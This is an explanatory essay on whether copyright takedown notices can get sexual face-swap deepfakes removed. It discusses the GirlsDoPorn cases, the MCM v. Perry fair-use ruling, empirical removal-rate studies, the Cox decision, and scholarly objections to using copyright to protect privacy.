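All 402 women could now send takedown notices, which the BBC expected to go to companies including Pornhub and Google (*GirlsDoPorn victims win rights to their videos*). One woman transferred her copyright to a company, MCM Group 22, so that it could send notices and, if necessary, sue. Such a transfer can also keep a victim's name off the notices.

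These women have come closer than anyone else to testing copyright as a performer's remedy against face swaps. In 2024 WIRED found 12 GirlsDoPorn videos on MrDeepFakes, then the largest deepfake site, with other people's faces swapped in. If the women in them were among the 402, each could have sent a takedown notice for her own video without a studio's help. Removing the video would also have helped the person whose face was added.

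A woman first had to know that the video existed. Searching for her own name probably wouldn't have found it, because the site's labels usually named the person whose face appeared. She or someone working for her would have had to recognise the room, her body or her voice, or use fingerprinting software.

Any of the 12 still on the site went offline when it closed in May 2025, whether or not anyone had proved who owned the footage. The closure didn't remove copies that viewers had saved or posted on other sites, and the women would have to send new notices for those.

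### One frame on Twitter

MCM Group 22 went to court over a different kind of use, a picture that Lyndon Perry posted on Twitter. In June 2022 the cryptocurrency lender Celsius Network stopped its customers from withdrawing money. Perry posted about this, then added the picture, which combined a still from a GirlsDoPorn video with a *Forbes* profile of a Celsius executive. The still showed a fully clothed woman sitting on a bed, with a caption about her studies in business and marketing. Both women were called Jessica, and Perry wrote "Same company btw", which implied that they were the same person.

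The woman in the video sent a takedown notice, and Twitter promptly removed the post. MCM then sued Perry for copyright infringement and asked the court to bar him from posting stills from the video again. In February 2026 Judge George Daniels, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the case before MCM could collect evidence. He held that Perry's fair use defence was clear from the complaint itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Use of Still from "Girls Do Porn" Video to Criticize Later Employer* reprints much of his opinion, and Loeb & Loeb's *MCM Group 22 LLC v. Perry* summarises the rest.

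Daniels first considered the purpose of the use. The film was pornography, while the post contained no nudity and commented on a company in the news. Perry had to justify copying this particular picture, and Daniels found that the public's interest in Celsius and its frozen accounts justified it. MCM argued that Perry had posted it to attract donations, but Daniels thought a commercial motive mattered little when the purpose was so different. He guessed that Perry had wanted to disparage the woman, and Celsius for perhaps employing her, and said that he didn't endorse that view.

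This reading of the post was generous, since whether an executive had once appeared in a porn film had no bearing on why customers couldn't get their money. Still, Perry could at least name a subject he was commenting on. Someone who puts an actress's face on the woman in the video and posts it on a porn site would be using the film for the same purpose as GirlsDoPorn did.

The second factor, the nature of the work, made little difference. Perry called the video "an interview and intercourse" and therefore factual, which would have helped him. Daniels couldn't tell from the complaint whether the video was factual or creative. He thought its earlier publication slightly favoured Perry, but treated the factor as neutral overall. In a case about a full face swap, the owner could gain a little by describing how the company staged and edited the film, though a trafficking victim may not want to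 argue that the recording of her abuse was creative.

The amount Perry had taken was one frame of a 46-minute video. MCM argued that the woman's face was the "heart" of the work because it identified her as a victim of sex trafficking. Daniels held that the test was whether the copied part could substitute for the original, and that the heart of this film was its explicit sex, none of which Perry had shown. That reasoning would count strongly against the maker of a face swap, who keeps the sex and removes only the woman's face, which Daniels considered unimportant.

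The last factor was the effect on the film's market. Daniels reasoned that a picture of a clothed woman talking about her degree would not be a substitute for anyone looking for porn. MCM argued that the real harm was renewed curiosity about the video and cited *Clean Flicks*, in which companies had sold films with the sex and swearing cut out. Daniels found that case too different because those companies had copied nearly whole films. A face-swapped film is much more like the *Clean Flicks* copies than Perry's post.

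On Daniels's reasoning, the maker of a face swap would probably lose on both purpose and amount. His best argument would be that the woman will never sell the film, so he hasn't cost her any money. Whittemore accepted a similar argument against Hogan, but the maker would still have to persuade a judge that the lack of sales outweighed the other two factors.

He would also find it harder to end the case as early as Perry did. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Daniels's court, revived the claim over the Michael Jordan video two months after Daniels's ruling. IP Update's *One frame is enough* (2026) takes that decision to mean that judges will seldom settle fair use on the complaint alone when someone has republished an entire work for commercial purposes. A face swap on a site with advertising could fit that description.

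MCM sued only for copyright infringement, not for defamation or false light, either of which would have dealt more directly with what the post implied about the woman. It apparently did not appeal. Twitter had removed the post without deciding whether it was fair use, and after the ruling MCM could no longer use copyright to stop Perry from posting it again.

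## How often do copyright notices get the material removed?

Twitter promptly removed Perry's post when the woman in the video sent a notice. Google and Bing grant nearly all the copyright complaints that meet their requirements, and in one test X deleted reported nudes within about a day. But many small porn sites leave a reported page up for two months or longer. Nobody seems to have measured how often a notice from the owner of source footage gets a face swap removed. The available figures come from complaints about deepfake sites in general, notices about other intimate imagery, and an experiment with AI-made nudes.

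### Complaints about deepfake sites

In March 2024, WIRED magazine counted the copyright complaints that Google had received about sites devoted to sexual deepfakes. Candid.Technology's *Deepfake content surge sparks urgent action from Google* reports more than 13,000 complaints, covering nearly 30,000 URLs. WIRED calculated that about 82% led to removal. Removal here means that Google dropped the page from its search results, while the video stayed on the site.

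The total doesn't show whether the senders claimed copyright in the source footage, the face images or the fake itself. A claim to the source footage would be the strongest. A claim to the face images, such as a streamer's claim to her broadcasts, would be weak unless the page also displayed one of her own pictures, for example as a thumbnail. Valid claims to the fake itself would be rare, since the woman in it didn't make it and its maker has no reason to want it removed.

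Candid.Technology mentions online creators and streamers among the women deepfakes threaten. Few of them own the copyright in porn films. If many of these women sent the complaints themselves, they probably claimed copyright in the pictures of their faces, or believed that a person owns any image of herself. Complaints from studios and their anti-piracy companies would more often have concerned the footage.

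Google would not have caught every mistaken claim. It refused when a woman asked it to delist court records about her on the grounds that her name was copyrightable. But a claim to a sex video is harder to reject, because Google can't tell from the video who filmed it. The 82% therefore measures how often Google accepted complaints, whether or not the sender had a valid claim.

The count also looks small compared with the amount of material. MrDeepFakes alone held about 43,000 videos in November 2023. Even if each of the 30,000 URLs had led to a different video on that site, Google would have received no complaint about roughly 30% of the site's videos.

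### Notices in the Lumen archive

For *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a team led from the University of Michigan, checked whether reported pages disappeared. They searched the Lumen archive for copyright notices using English terms such as "revenge porn", "sextortion" and "intimate abuse", then used a version of GPT-4 to discard irrelevant notices and sort the rest into two groups. Commercial notices concerned material made for sale, such as OnlyFans videos, and usually came from performers or their representatives. Non-commercial notices concerned private pictures that someone had shared without consent or recorded illegally. The lead author checked 50 of the model's decisions at each step and disagreed with only one.

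The team began in August 2024 with notices from the previous four weeks and added new ones every day for another four weeks. Each day, one program checked whether every page still loaded, and another checked whether Google still listed it. If a notice named more than 50 URLs, the team followed a random 50 of them. The final set contained 1,564 notices (1,514 commercial and 50 non-commercial) naming 70,502 URLs.

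| Time since the notice | Gone from the host | Delisted by Google |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 4.02% | 10.32% |
| 61 days | 47.43% | 99.96% |

Half of the pages had disappeared from Google's results after 11.37 days. The team could not give a comparable figure for hosts because fewer than half of the pages disappeared from them in the 61 days.

These percentages are estimates because the team couldn't watch every page for 61 days. A page reported in the last week of the study was under observation for only a few days. The team used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive when some leave a trial early. The estimated share of pages still up after day *t* is the product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) for every day *i* up to *t*, where *d*ᵢ is the number of pages that disappeared on day *i* after a notice and *n*ᵢ is the number still up and under observation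 just before. If 2 of 100 pages disappear on the first day, and 4 of the 80 still up and under observation disappear on the second, the estimate is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93% still up after two days.

The method makes good use of incomplete data, but it can make the evidence look more extensive than it is. The team recorded 5,535 disappearances from hosts, about 8% of the URLs named in the notices. The 47.43% is an estimate of what would have happened if the team had followed every page for the full period, and for the later part of that period it relies on the smaller number of pages the team watched that long.

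Hosts had removed about 6.5% of commercial pages after a week and 47% by the end. Among non-commercial pages, the share still up fell from 95% on day five to 64% on day six, and levelled off at 39% by day 50. The one-day drop of 31 percentage points suggests that one or two sites removed many pages at once. The 50 non-commercial notices named 3,483 URLs, and pages named in the same notice are likely to be on the same site and to be kept or removed together, so this group offers much less independent evidence than the number of URLs implies. Google also delisted non-commercial pages faster, with 58% gone within three days and 87% within a week, compared with 31% of commercial pages within a week.

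A more serious limitation of the host figures is that the study had no record of whether the hosts had received a notice. Every notice in this part of the study went to Google, and Lumen rarely receives notices sent to small sites. Li and colleagues assume that most people complain to the host first, or to the host and Google at once. If so, the study started timing removals too late, and the true removal times are longer than the ones it measured. Hosts that removed a page promptly would also be missing from the data, since the sender would have had less reason to write to Google. But if some hosts never got a notice, their failure to remove anything is not evidence about whether notices work.

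A disappearance isn't necessarily a response to a notice either. The program counted a page as removed if it returned an error, redirected the visitor, or contained words such as "not available". It would therefore also count a page that the uploader had deleted, or one whose whole site had gone offline, as MrDeepFakes did in 2025. The figures show how long reported pages stay up, which is what matters to a victim, but they don't separate the effect of copyright from other causes of removal.

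The team found only a small number of notices about deepfakes in this study and thought that, in theory, the archive should contain none, because the person shown in a deepfake doesn't own the copyright in it. That reasoning leaves out the owner of the source footage, who can send a valid notice. It is also hard to reconcile with the 13,000 complaints that WIRED had counted a few months earlier. The search terms probably explain much of the difference, since none of them was "deepfake", "face swap" or "AI". A studio reporting an altered copy of its film has no reason to write "revenge porn" in its notice and may not mention the new face either.

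### Fifty fake nudes on X

Some of the same researchers tested copyright notices by sending them to a platform that hosts pictures. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make topless pictures of five women who don't exist. They checked with reverse image searches and facial recognition that none of the faces matched a real person. The paper was not formally published until October 2026.

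The team opened ten new accounts on X and posted all five pictures from each, for a total of 50 posts. Ten to twelve days later, the researchers reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, writing "This is a photo of me" and asking X to remove it. A week after that, they reported the other 25 posts as copyright infringement, stating that they owned the copyright. They filed a separate report for each post and watched the posts for 21 days.

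X deleted all 25 posts reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours. Deletion took 20.3 hours on average and about 13 hours at the fastest. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them and emailed each a copy of the report, including the sender's details. It removed none of the 25 posts reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks and did not penalize the accounts that had posted them.

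The contrast is too large to be chance, but 25 out of 25 doesn't prove that X removes everything. If X made 25 independent decisions, a 95% confidence interval for its removal rate would run from about 86% to 100%. But X appears to have handled the reports in batches, since it deleted all the pictures of each woman within minutes of each other. If it made only five decisions, one per woman, the interval would start at about 48%.

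Some features of the design could have widened the gap. X's nudity form asked for official ID, which the invented women in the pictures couldn't have, so real victims might have had more success with it. The copyright reports were also longer. When the team sent a short copyright message in an early test, X asked for more information, and the team then added the formal statements that the DMCA requires. A victim who doesn't know about those statements might fail on her first attempt. The test was also easier than many real cases because nobody was trying to keep the pictures up. The posts averaged about eight views each, and no uploader filed a counter-notice.

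The researchers probably had no copyright to enforce, because they had made the pictures by prompting an image generator and US copyright law requires a human author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), a person who only supplies prompts does not own the copyright in the output. Someone can own the parts of an image that she arranged or modified herself, or an original work of hers that remains visible in it, but neither seems to apply here. The Supreme Court left the human authorship requirement in place on March 2, 2026, when it declined to hear computer scientist Stephen Thaler's appeal over a picture his software had made (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

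The reports nevertheless stated that the sender was the copyright owner and declared, under penalty of perjury, that the sender had authority to act. The researchers acknowledged that they were using the DMCA outside its intended purpose and compared their work to audits of job sites in which other researchers invented applicants. Their reports included a link to the "original" picture, and X apparently asked for nothing more. In an early test, adding a visible watermark to the original did not change how quickly X acted.

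The audit measures how X treats a copyright notice that looks complete, and doesn't show that the claim has to be true. A studio or creator with a genuine claim to the source footage should do at least as well. A woman whose face is in a face swap but who owns none of the footage would have to make the same statement falsely to use this route, with legal risks that the researchers accepted as part of an experiment.

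X can no longer legally ignore nudity reports, because a federal law has required platforms since May 19, 2026 to remove intimate imagery within 48 hours of a valid request. Nobody has published a repeat of the audit under that rule. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li on the original result: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't."

### What Google and Bing report

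Search engines publish totals for all copyright complaints, most of which have nothing to do with sex. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, rights holders reported more than five billion URLs to Google Search in 2025, compared with 250,000 notices fifteen years earlier. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, reported more than 3.2 billion of those URLs.

Google removed about 54% of the reported URLs. Another 35% were not yet in its index, so it blocked them from future results. It had already received a complaint about another 8%, and it took no action on about 3%, usually because it noticed a mistake. Excluding the URLs that were not in its index or had already been reported, Google removed about 95%, so the 54% understates how willing it is to remove material.

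Microsoft reports an even higher rate for its search engine, Bing. From January to June 2026, it received requests to remove 254,670,551 URLs and accepted the requests for 99.71% of those URLs, rejecting 728,610. This total covers only "compliant" requests, so it leaves out any that Microsoft found incomplete. It also excludes Bing's image and video search, where a victim may care most about the material being found.

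Face swaps are a tiny part of either total, and neither company counts them separately. Bulk senders such as Link-Busters repeatedly report the same kinds of piracy site, using software that rarely makes errors in the form. A woman sending a notice about one video might have less success, because she is more likely to leave something out or describe the original badly. Google's reasons for refusing notices include missing information and failure to find the copied material on the page.

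The adult industry is one of the largest senders of copyright notices. MG Premium, which enforces copyright for Pornhub's parent company, Aylo, asked Google to remove 390 million URLs in 2025, more than anyone except the removal firms Link-Busters and Rivendell. Some of those pages may well have contained face swaps, since a film's owner can report an altered copy without noticing or caring that the face has changed.

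Google says it processes a request in about six hours on average, but the pages in the Lumen study took a median of 11.37 days to leave its results. Google's average covers every request sent through its form, most of them automated reports about pirated books and films, while requests about intimate imagery may need human review. Google can also finish processing a request before the page drops out of the results that the researchers' program was checking. It is not certain that either difference explains the gap. The Lumen figure is the more cautious one for a victim to plan around.

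### Search engines, platforms and small sites

The gap between Google's results and those of the hosts mostly reflects what each is asked to do. Google loses little by delisting a page, because it drops one search result out of billions and the page's owner is seldom a customer. A porn site that deletes a popular video loses the visitors and advertising it brought in, so it has a reason to wait until it thinks the copyright owner might sue.

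Delisting still helps, because people who look up a woman's name after meeting her, or before hiring her, mostly use a search engine, and a fake that they can't find does less harm. Li and colleagues' figures support sending notices to Google and the host at the same time, since the host can take months to act. But people who already visit the site, or who get a link from a friend, can still see the fake. Delisting also affects only the search engine that received the notice, so a page that Google has dropped can still appear in Bing.

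The size of the host also matters. X, then called Twitter, received more than 150,000 copyright notices in a year, and it has a form and a routine for handling them, including suspending accounts it finds responsible. The Lumen study looked at 3,521 sites named in non-commercial notices over two years and identified 13 that ranked among the worst 20 by both number of notices and number of URLs. Twelve of the 13 were too small to rank among the 2,500 most visited sites in their category, though each drew between 1.6 million and 55 million visits a month. Ten of them offered a way to request removal under the DMCA, but that doesn't mean anyone reads the requests.

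A large platform with a public reputation, staff and assets in the United States is easy to sue, unlike a small site that hides who runs it. Sites devoted to face swaps are more like the small site. The 25-hour response from X is therefore a good guide to what happens when somebody posts a face swap on a major social network, but not on the specialist sites where most of them first appear.

Even after a quick deletion, the material may still be online or return. Before the audit, the team found that when they reported a picture, X didn't remove identical copies, whether the same account or a different one had posted them. Suppose an uploader posts ten copies of a face swap and the studio finds and reports four. If X deletes all four, the studio's notices have a 100% success rate, but six copies are still up. A notice also doesn't prevent the uploader from posting the video again the next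 day. Fingerprinting can find identical copies automatically, but Fortune reports that people who steal creators' videos alter them slightly, which helps them evade automated detection.

### What *Cox* changes

All three studies predate the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling in *Cox v. Sony* that merely knowing about users' infringement doesn't make a company liable for contributing to it. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but they disagreed about why, and that disagreement bears directly on whether hosts will keep responding to notices.

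Under Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion, a company that doesn't meet the conditions of the DMCA safe harbour loses a defence but doesn't become liable for that reason alone, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026). The sender of a notice still needs some other ground for suing the company.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because the record companies hadn't proved that it intended to help its customers infringe. She concurred only in the judgment (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*) and thought the majority had gone too far by ruling out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. In her view, Congress designed the safe harbour to give providers a reason to take reasonable steps against infringement, and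 a company that wouldn't be liable anyway has no reason to qualify for it. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) quotes her warning that the ruling leads to the safe harbour's "obsolescence".

If she is right, removal rates should fall, starting with hosts that have always complied reluctantly. A small porn site that used to delete half the videos reported to it might now delete fewer, because learning of an infringement from a notice is no longer enough to make it liable. X could also respond to copyright reports more slowly if legal pressure was the reason it responded.

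The early figures from Bing don't show this happening. Microsoft's total for the first half of 2026 includes about three months after *Cox*. Even if all its rejections came in those three months, it would have rejected only about 0.6% of the URLs reported in that period, assuming requests arrived at a steady pace. That fits the view of the law firm Perkins Coie, which expected most services to keep following the DMCA as extra protection. But a large search engine is the recipient least likely to change its habits, because it already has an automated system and gains nothing by refusing. The hosts in the Lumen study would be a better test, but nobody has repeated that study since the ruling.

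### One thousand reported URLs

Applied to the same number of URLs, the rates look like this:

| Measure | What happened to the material | After two days | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED's count of deepfake complaints | Google delisted the page | No figure | 820 |
| Lumen study, hosts | The page disappeared | 40 | 474 after 61 days |
| Lumen study, Google | Google delisted the page | 103 | Nearly all 1,000 after 61 days |
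| X audit, copyright reports | X deleted the post | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| X audit, nudity reports | X left the post up | 0 | 0 after 21 days |
| Google Search, all complaints in 2025 | Google delisted the page | No figure | 540, with 350 more blocked in advance |
| Bing, all complaints in early 2026 | Microsoft accepted the request | No figure | 997 |

The figure of 820 depends on WIRED's percentage holding for URLs as well as for complaints. A complaint can name several URLs, so the figure would be different if complaints that named many URLs succeeded more or less often than those that named few.

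These rates cannot be meaningfully combined to estimate how many pages would remain both online and listed by Google. The Lumen study suggests that 526 of 1,000 pages would still be online after 61 days, and WIRED's count suggests that Google would still list 180. Multiplying 52.6% by 18% gives about 95 pages, but that figure is correct only if a page's chance of leaving Google is unrelated to its chance of leaving the host.

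The two are closely connected, because Google eventually drops a page that its host has deleted. So the 180 pages that Google still lists would mostly be among the 526 that are still online, and the number that are both listed and online could be as high as 180, nearly twice the product. The figures alone are also consistent with an overlap of zero, if Google happened to list only pages that hosts had recently deleted.

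The rates also describe different material. WIRED counted complaints about deepfake sites, while the Lumen team followed notices that were mostly about OnlyFans videos and other commercial porn. The audit used pictures of imaginary women on one platform. A rate from one of these groups can't be assumed to apply to survivors whose images fall in another.

Anyone who knows where the copies are hosted can roughly estimate how many will be removed. Suppose a studio finds 1,000 copies of a face swap, 100 on X and 900 on small sites. If X deletes all its copies and the small sites behave like the hosts in the Lumen study, 136 copies would be gone after two days and about 527 after two months. With 900 copies on X and 100 on small sites, about 904 would be gone after two days. The mix of hosts matters more than what the studio writes in its notices. This calculation assumes that the Lumen hosts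 received notices and that nobody reposts anything, so it is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting the outcome of one.

### Fakes that nobody reports

These rates cover only material that somebody has already found and reported. Li and colleagues point out in the Lumen study that nobody knows what proportion of victims use the DMCA. They suspect that the victims who do are those who know most about technology and the law, so the notices in the archive may come from cases that were easier than average to pursue.

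Owners of source footage often never learn that a face swap exists, since its label usually names somebody else. Suarez, a creator with nearly 500,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok who was interviewed by Fortune, learned about altered copies of her videos because her fans kept sending them to her. They told her that the videos looked just like hers but with another face. Most of her TikToks were filmed at her parents' home, and the fans recognised the background. A performer with fewer fans, or one who worked in a rented studio, would probably never hear of such a copy.

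Some people who find a fake decide not to report it, or give up. *Mapping the Burden*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes the reporting systems for intimate imagery as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) examines how victims report such imagery and argues that the way platforms are built and run adds to the harm. Li told Hindi that victims have to search for their own abuse, document it, report it, check what happened, and start again when it appears on another site.

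Fakes shared in private messages have no URL to report, so none of the figures include them. Among the rest, notices can remove a large share of reported fakes but only a small share of all fakes. If copyright owners reported one face swap in ten and notices removed half of those, notices would have removed 5% of the total. Nobody has measured what share of face swaps owners report.

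## What are the objections to using copyright to protect privacy?

Many copyright scholars think victims of intimate imagery shouldn't use copyright, even when it works. They mostly debate nude selfies and other material that is private but true. A sexual face swap is false and usually copies a commercial film, so some of their objections are weaker in that case and others are stronger.

### What copyright is for

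The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyright to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". On the usual account, authors create more when nobody else can sell copies of their work, so the public gets more books, films and music. A woman who reports a leaked selfie has no sales to protect, and she wants fewer people to see her work. *Weaponizing Copyright* (Smith, 2021) applies its title phrase to any use of copyright for purposes like hers, including uses that seem justified.

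Two prominent judges have rejected the practice. Pierre Leval, who later wrote the *Romanova* opinion, called copyright "grotesquely inappropriate to protect privacy" in 1990. Margaret McKeown, who wrote the majority opinion in *Garcia*, sympathises with people who have few other remedies but argues that copyright "cannot be everything to everybody".

In *Copyright's Memory Hole*, Goldman and Silbey (2020) worry more about what the public loses when material is removed. The title refers to the chutes in George Orwell's *1984* that officials use to destroy inconvenient records. A private-facts claim generally fails if the public has a legitimate interest in the facts, and truth defeats a defamation claim. Copyright has neither of these protections for true speech. It does have fair use, but a website can remove material without considering whether fair use applies.

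Smith gives examples of what copyright claims can suppress. Stacy Makhnevich, a New York dentist, had patients sign over the copyright in any review they might write of her. When a patient complained on Yelp that she had overcharged him by about $4,000, her office sent Yelp a takedown notice and demanded $100 a day from him. James Joyce's estate threatened Carol Shloss, a scholar who wanted to quote family documents in a book about Joyce's daughter Lucia. Shloss cut much of her evidence, although the estate had not sued. She later put the material online, sued the estate and won a settlement.

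The technology lawyer Matt Schruers thinks plaintiffs choose copyright because its remedies are stronger. Techdirt's *Since Copyright Is So Handy For Censorship, It's Tempting To Use It* quotes his list: injunctions, statutory damages, quick takedowns, and liability for companies other than the wrongdoer. *Cox* has since reduced those companies' liability, but most victims want takedowns.

Goldman and Silbey accept some uses of copyright to protect privacy. If an author has never released a work, the threat of exposure might discourage her from writing or recording anything that personal again. Protecting her privacy therefore also protects her reason to create. But they think the conflict with free speech is too great in most cases.

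Bambauer's 2014 article *Exposed* takes the same idea much further. He argues that intimate pictures are valuable to the couples who make them, and that people will make fewer if anyone can post them. He therefore proposes adding a right to the Copyright Act that would let any identifiable person in an intimate picture or video block others from distributing or displaying it without her consent, no matter who took it.

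Bambauer prefers copyright to privacy law partly because of Section 230 and, according to extracts from his article on the blog barnoldlaw (2013), partly because of the First Amendment. Courts have cited it to protect a radio station that broadcast an illegally recorded conversation and a newspaper that named a child who had been raped. He infers that even if Congress changed Section 230, privacy law might reach only the person who first leaked a picture, not the sites that republished it.

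Tushnet (2014), in *How Many Wrongs Make a Copyright?*, replies to Bambauer that encouraging intimacy isn't the same as encouraging creativity. His proposed right would change who counts as an author, what counts as infringement, and which defences and remedies apply. She thinks his real target is Section 230, and that people who want websites to do more for privacy should argue for that directly.

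Tushnet's criticism is convincing against a new right that has little to do with authorship. It is much weaker against a woman's use of existing copyright law to report her own selfie. Bambauer's right would also fit face swaps badly, because the streamer whom viewers can identify was never filmed having sex, and the performer who was filmed may no longer be identifiable without her face.

Gilden, another law professor, accepts in *Sex, Death, and Intellectual Property* (2018) that intellectual property is "doing work that it was not intended to do", but says this is okay. Pictures shape how other people see us, and copyright gives us some control over them. He complains that scholars have mostly ignored the people who use copyright this way.

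In later work Gilden argues that courts already protect privacy through copyright but describe it as a matter of markets. In *Monge v. Maya Magazines* (2012), a gossip magazine had published six leaked photographs of the pop singer Noelia Monge's secret wedding to her agent. The couple had never tried to sell the pictures, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for them, partly because the magazine had destroyed a market they might have wanted to use later. That reasoning is plausible for a singer's wedding photographs but not for a schoolteacher's nude selfies, so Gilden wants judges to discuss the real interests openly.

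The legal scholar Shyamkrishna Balganesh argues, as Smith reports, that using copyright to protect privacy is almost as old as copyright itself. In the eighteenth century, an English court used copyright to stop a widow from publishing family letters after the heirs objected.

Even people who accept privacy as a proper reason for a copyright claim have trouble saying which claims to allow. Slade Neighbors sued his former girlfriend for copyright infringement after she made his abusive texts and emails public. He was using the claim both to protect private messages and to silence a woman he had abused, so a rule that favoured privacy might have helped him.

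One objection is that people can use copyright to suppress true information for personal reasons, but sexual face swaps mostly avoid this problem. A studio that reports an altered copy of its film is using copyright for its ordinary purpose, even if the person whose face was added also benefits. Someone who acquires the copyright in the footage only to remove the fake has a personal motive, but the public loses a false video and can still watch the original. However, if a news site prints a frame from a face swap to report on it, a takedown notice against the article would remove true information about the fake.

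### A property claim for a sexual injury

The British law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley object to the name "revenge porn", which suggests that the victim provoked somebody and that the result is a kind of entertainment. In *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2017), they argue that the law should treat the practice as sexual abuse that violates a person's dignity and sexual autonomy, but a copyright notice describes it as unauthorised copying. Copyright also gives two women who suffer the same abuse different rights if one took the picture herself and the other's boyfriend took it.

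Smith also worries that if victims rely on copyright, courts may take their privacy claims less seriously and lawmakers may feel less pressure to pass better laws. The second fear hasn't come true in the United States. Nine states had laws aimed at revenge porn in 2014, and 48 now have specific laws against distributing intimate imagery without consent, according to the digital rights group EFF. Copyright may still have slowed that change.

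Aislinn O'Connell and Ksenia Bakina made the practical case for copyright in Britain in *Using IP Rights to Protect Human Rights* (2020). Sharing private sexual pictures to cause distress has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015, but a conviction doesn't take the pictures off a website. Copyright arises automatically in Britain too, and the large American platforms accept copyright notices from abroad. A victim can report the abuse to the police and also send the host an infringement notice.

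British courts can also hear privacy and copyright claims together. Meghan Markle won on both after a tabloid printed large parts of a private letter she had written to her father.

The objection has more force against face swaps than against selfies. A woman who reports her selfie is acting for herself, but a studio that reports a face swap is complaining about the use of its film, in which the woman whose face was added may not appear at all. Smith describes a second case with an odd result. Kristina Hill had photographed two men kissing for their engagement, and a group opposed to same-sex marriage put the picture on political mailers. In 2014 a federal judge in Colorado let Hill's copyright claim as the photographer continue but dismissed the couple's claim over the use of their likeness, even though the mailers insulted the two men.

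These objections are good reasons to want a law that gives the person shown a claim of her own, but they don't justify a studio leaving the video up until then.

### What the sender has to reveal

A woman who sends a takedown notice may reveal her name and address to the man harassing her, because hosts often forward the notice to the uploader, as X did in the audit.

Section 512 doesn't require the owner's name, so a lawyer, a friend or a removal firm can sign the notice and give their own address. But many websites ask whom the agent represents, so the owner's name may still reach the uploader. Transferring the copyright to a company, as one of the GirlsDoPorn women did, gives better protection, because the company can then truthfully name itself as the owner.

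Notices to Google leave a more public record in the Lumen archive, which removes contact details such as telephone numbers but may keep a name. A woman who uses an agent should check that the agent hasn't put her name in the description of the work.

An agent can't protect her anonymity as easily if the uploader sends a counter-notice. To keep the video down, the copyright owner must sue the uploader within about two weeks, and American courts normally expect plaintiffs to use their real names. Some judges make exceptions, as they did for the former law student who sued David Elam as Jane Doe.

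Registering the copyright also exposes the victim. Smith describes Hilary (a pseudonym), whose former partner posted nude selfies and videos she had sent him. She applied to register more than 100 images with the Copyright Office before demanding that websites remove them. Registration requires a copy of the work, so she had to send strangers at the office the pictures she wanted to keep private. Registration also creates a public record, which Gilden proposes making anonymous in cases like hers.

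This objection mostly doesn't apply to the woman whose face is in a face swap, because the studio or its removal firm sends the notice. She would reveal her name only if she signed as the studio's representative, so she would do better to ask the studio to sign. The risk falls on independent creators, who own their footage but often work under a stage name. Someone who has already stolen a creator's videos could learn her legal name from the notice.

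### Buying a photograph to bury it

Copyright is transferable, so someone who dislikes a picture can buy the right to suppress it. Raanan Katz, a Florida property developer and part-owner of the Miami Heat basketball team, tried this with a newspaper photograph of himself with his tongue sticking out. Irina Chevaldina, a former tenant of one of his shopping centres, had used the picture in 25 blog posts attacking his business practices. In some of them she cut out his head and put it on a cartoon.

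Katz bought the copyright from the photographer and sued Chevaldina and Google, which hosted her blog. In *Katz v. Google* (2015), the Eleventh Circuit ruled that Chevaldina's posts were fair use. She had used the picture to criticise him and wasn't selling anything. The photograph was a candid shot that a newspaper had already published. Because Katz had bought the copyright to keep people from seeing the picture, Chevaldina couldn't have damaged any market for it.

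The decision answers part of the censorship objection, since it shows that a judge can recognise an owner who wants only to silence a critic. But Chevaldina had to defend a federal lawsuit and an appeal to get that result, and many bloggers would have deleted the picture instead.

The last part of the court's reasoning could also hurt a victim. If a woman bought the copyright in the source footage of a sexual face swap, she would not intend to sell the footage, just as Katz did not intend to sell his photograph, so the maker of the face swap could also argue that he had harmed no market. He would lack Chevaldina's other arguments, because he would have copied a whole staged film without criticising anyone. The woman should still win in most cases, though her case would be weaker than that of a studio that sells the film.

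Catherine Bosley, the news anchor who bought the pictures of herself in a wet T-shirt contest, had much the same motive as Katz, but she won. The outcomes differed because *Hustler* used her pictures to entertain paying readers, while Chevaldina used Katz's to support an argument about him.

### False and mistaken notices

Katz owned the copyright in the picture, but a person who sends a takedown notice needs only to claim ownership, and the host has little reason to check. According to the EFF, a copyright claim is one of the fastest ways to get embarrassing material removed.

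Some people who send takedown notices do own the copyright but use it for bad reasons, such as burying their own past statements. In early 2020, the television doctor Drew Pinsky repeatedly played down the coronavirus, and a YouTube user edited his statements into a five-minute video. Pinsky's company had YouTube remove it, and he warned people who had shared it that copyright infringement was a crime. The video later came back. Smith points out that we hear about the failed attempts because successful ones leave little trace.

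Other senders falsely claim to own the copyright. Some copy a critical news story onto a new blog, backdate the copy, and then report the original as the infringement. Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, reported in 2022 finding more than 30,000 notices that appeared to use this method. In 2026, Google removed stories by *Press Gazette*, a British publication about the news business, from its search results because of false notices. Someone who notices that a search result is missing may not know that anyone sent a notice.

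Honest senders make mistakes too, particularly when software writes the notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google Search. In about one in twenty-five, the reported page plainly didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. More than a quarter raised other questions about their validity. Removal firms may have better software now, but they also send far more requests. If 1% of the five billion URLs that rights holders reported to Google in 2025 were mistakes, that would be 50 million pages.

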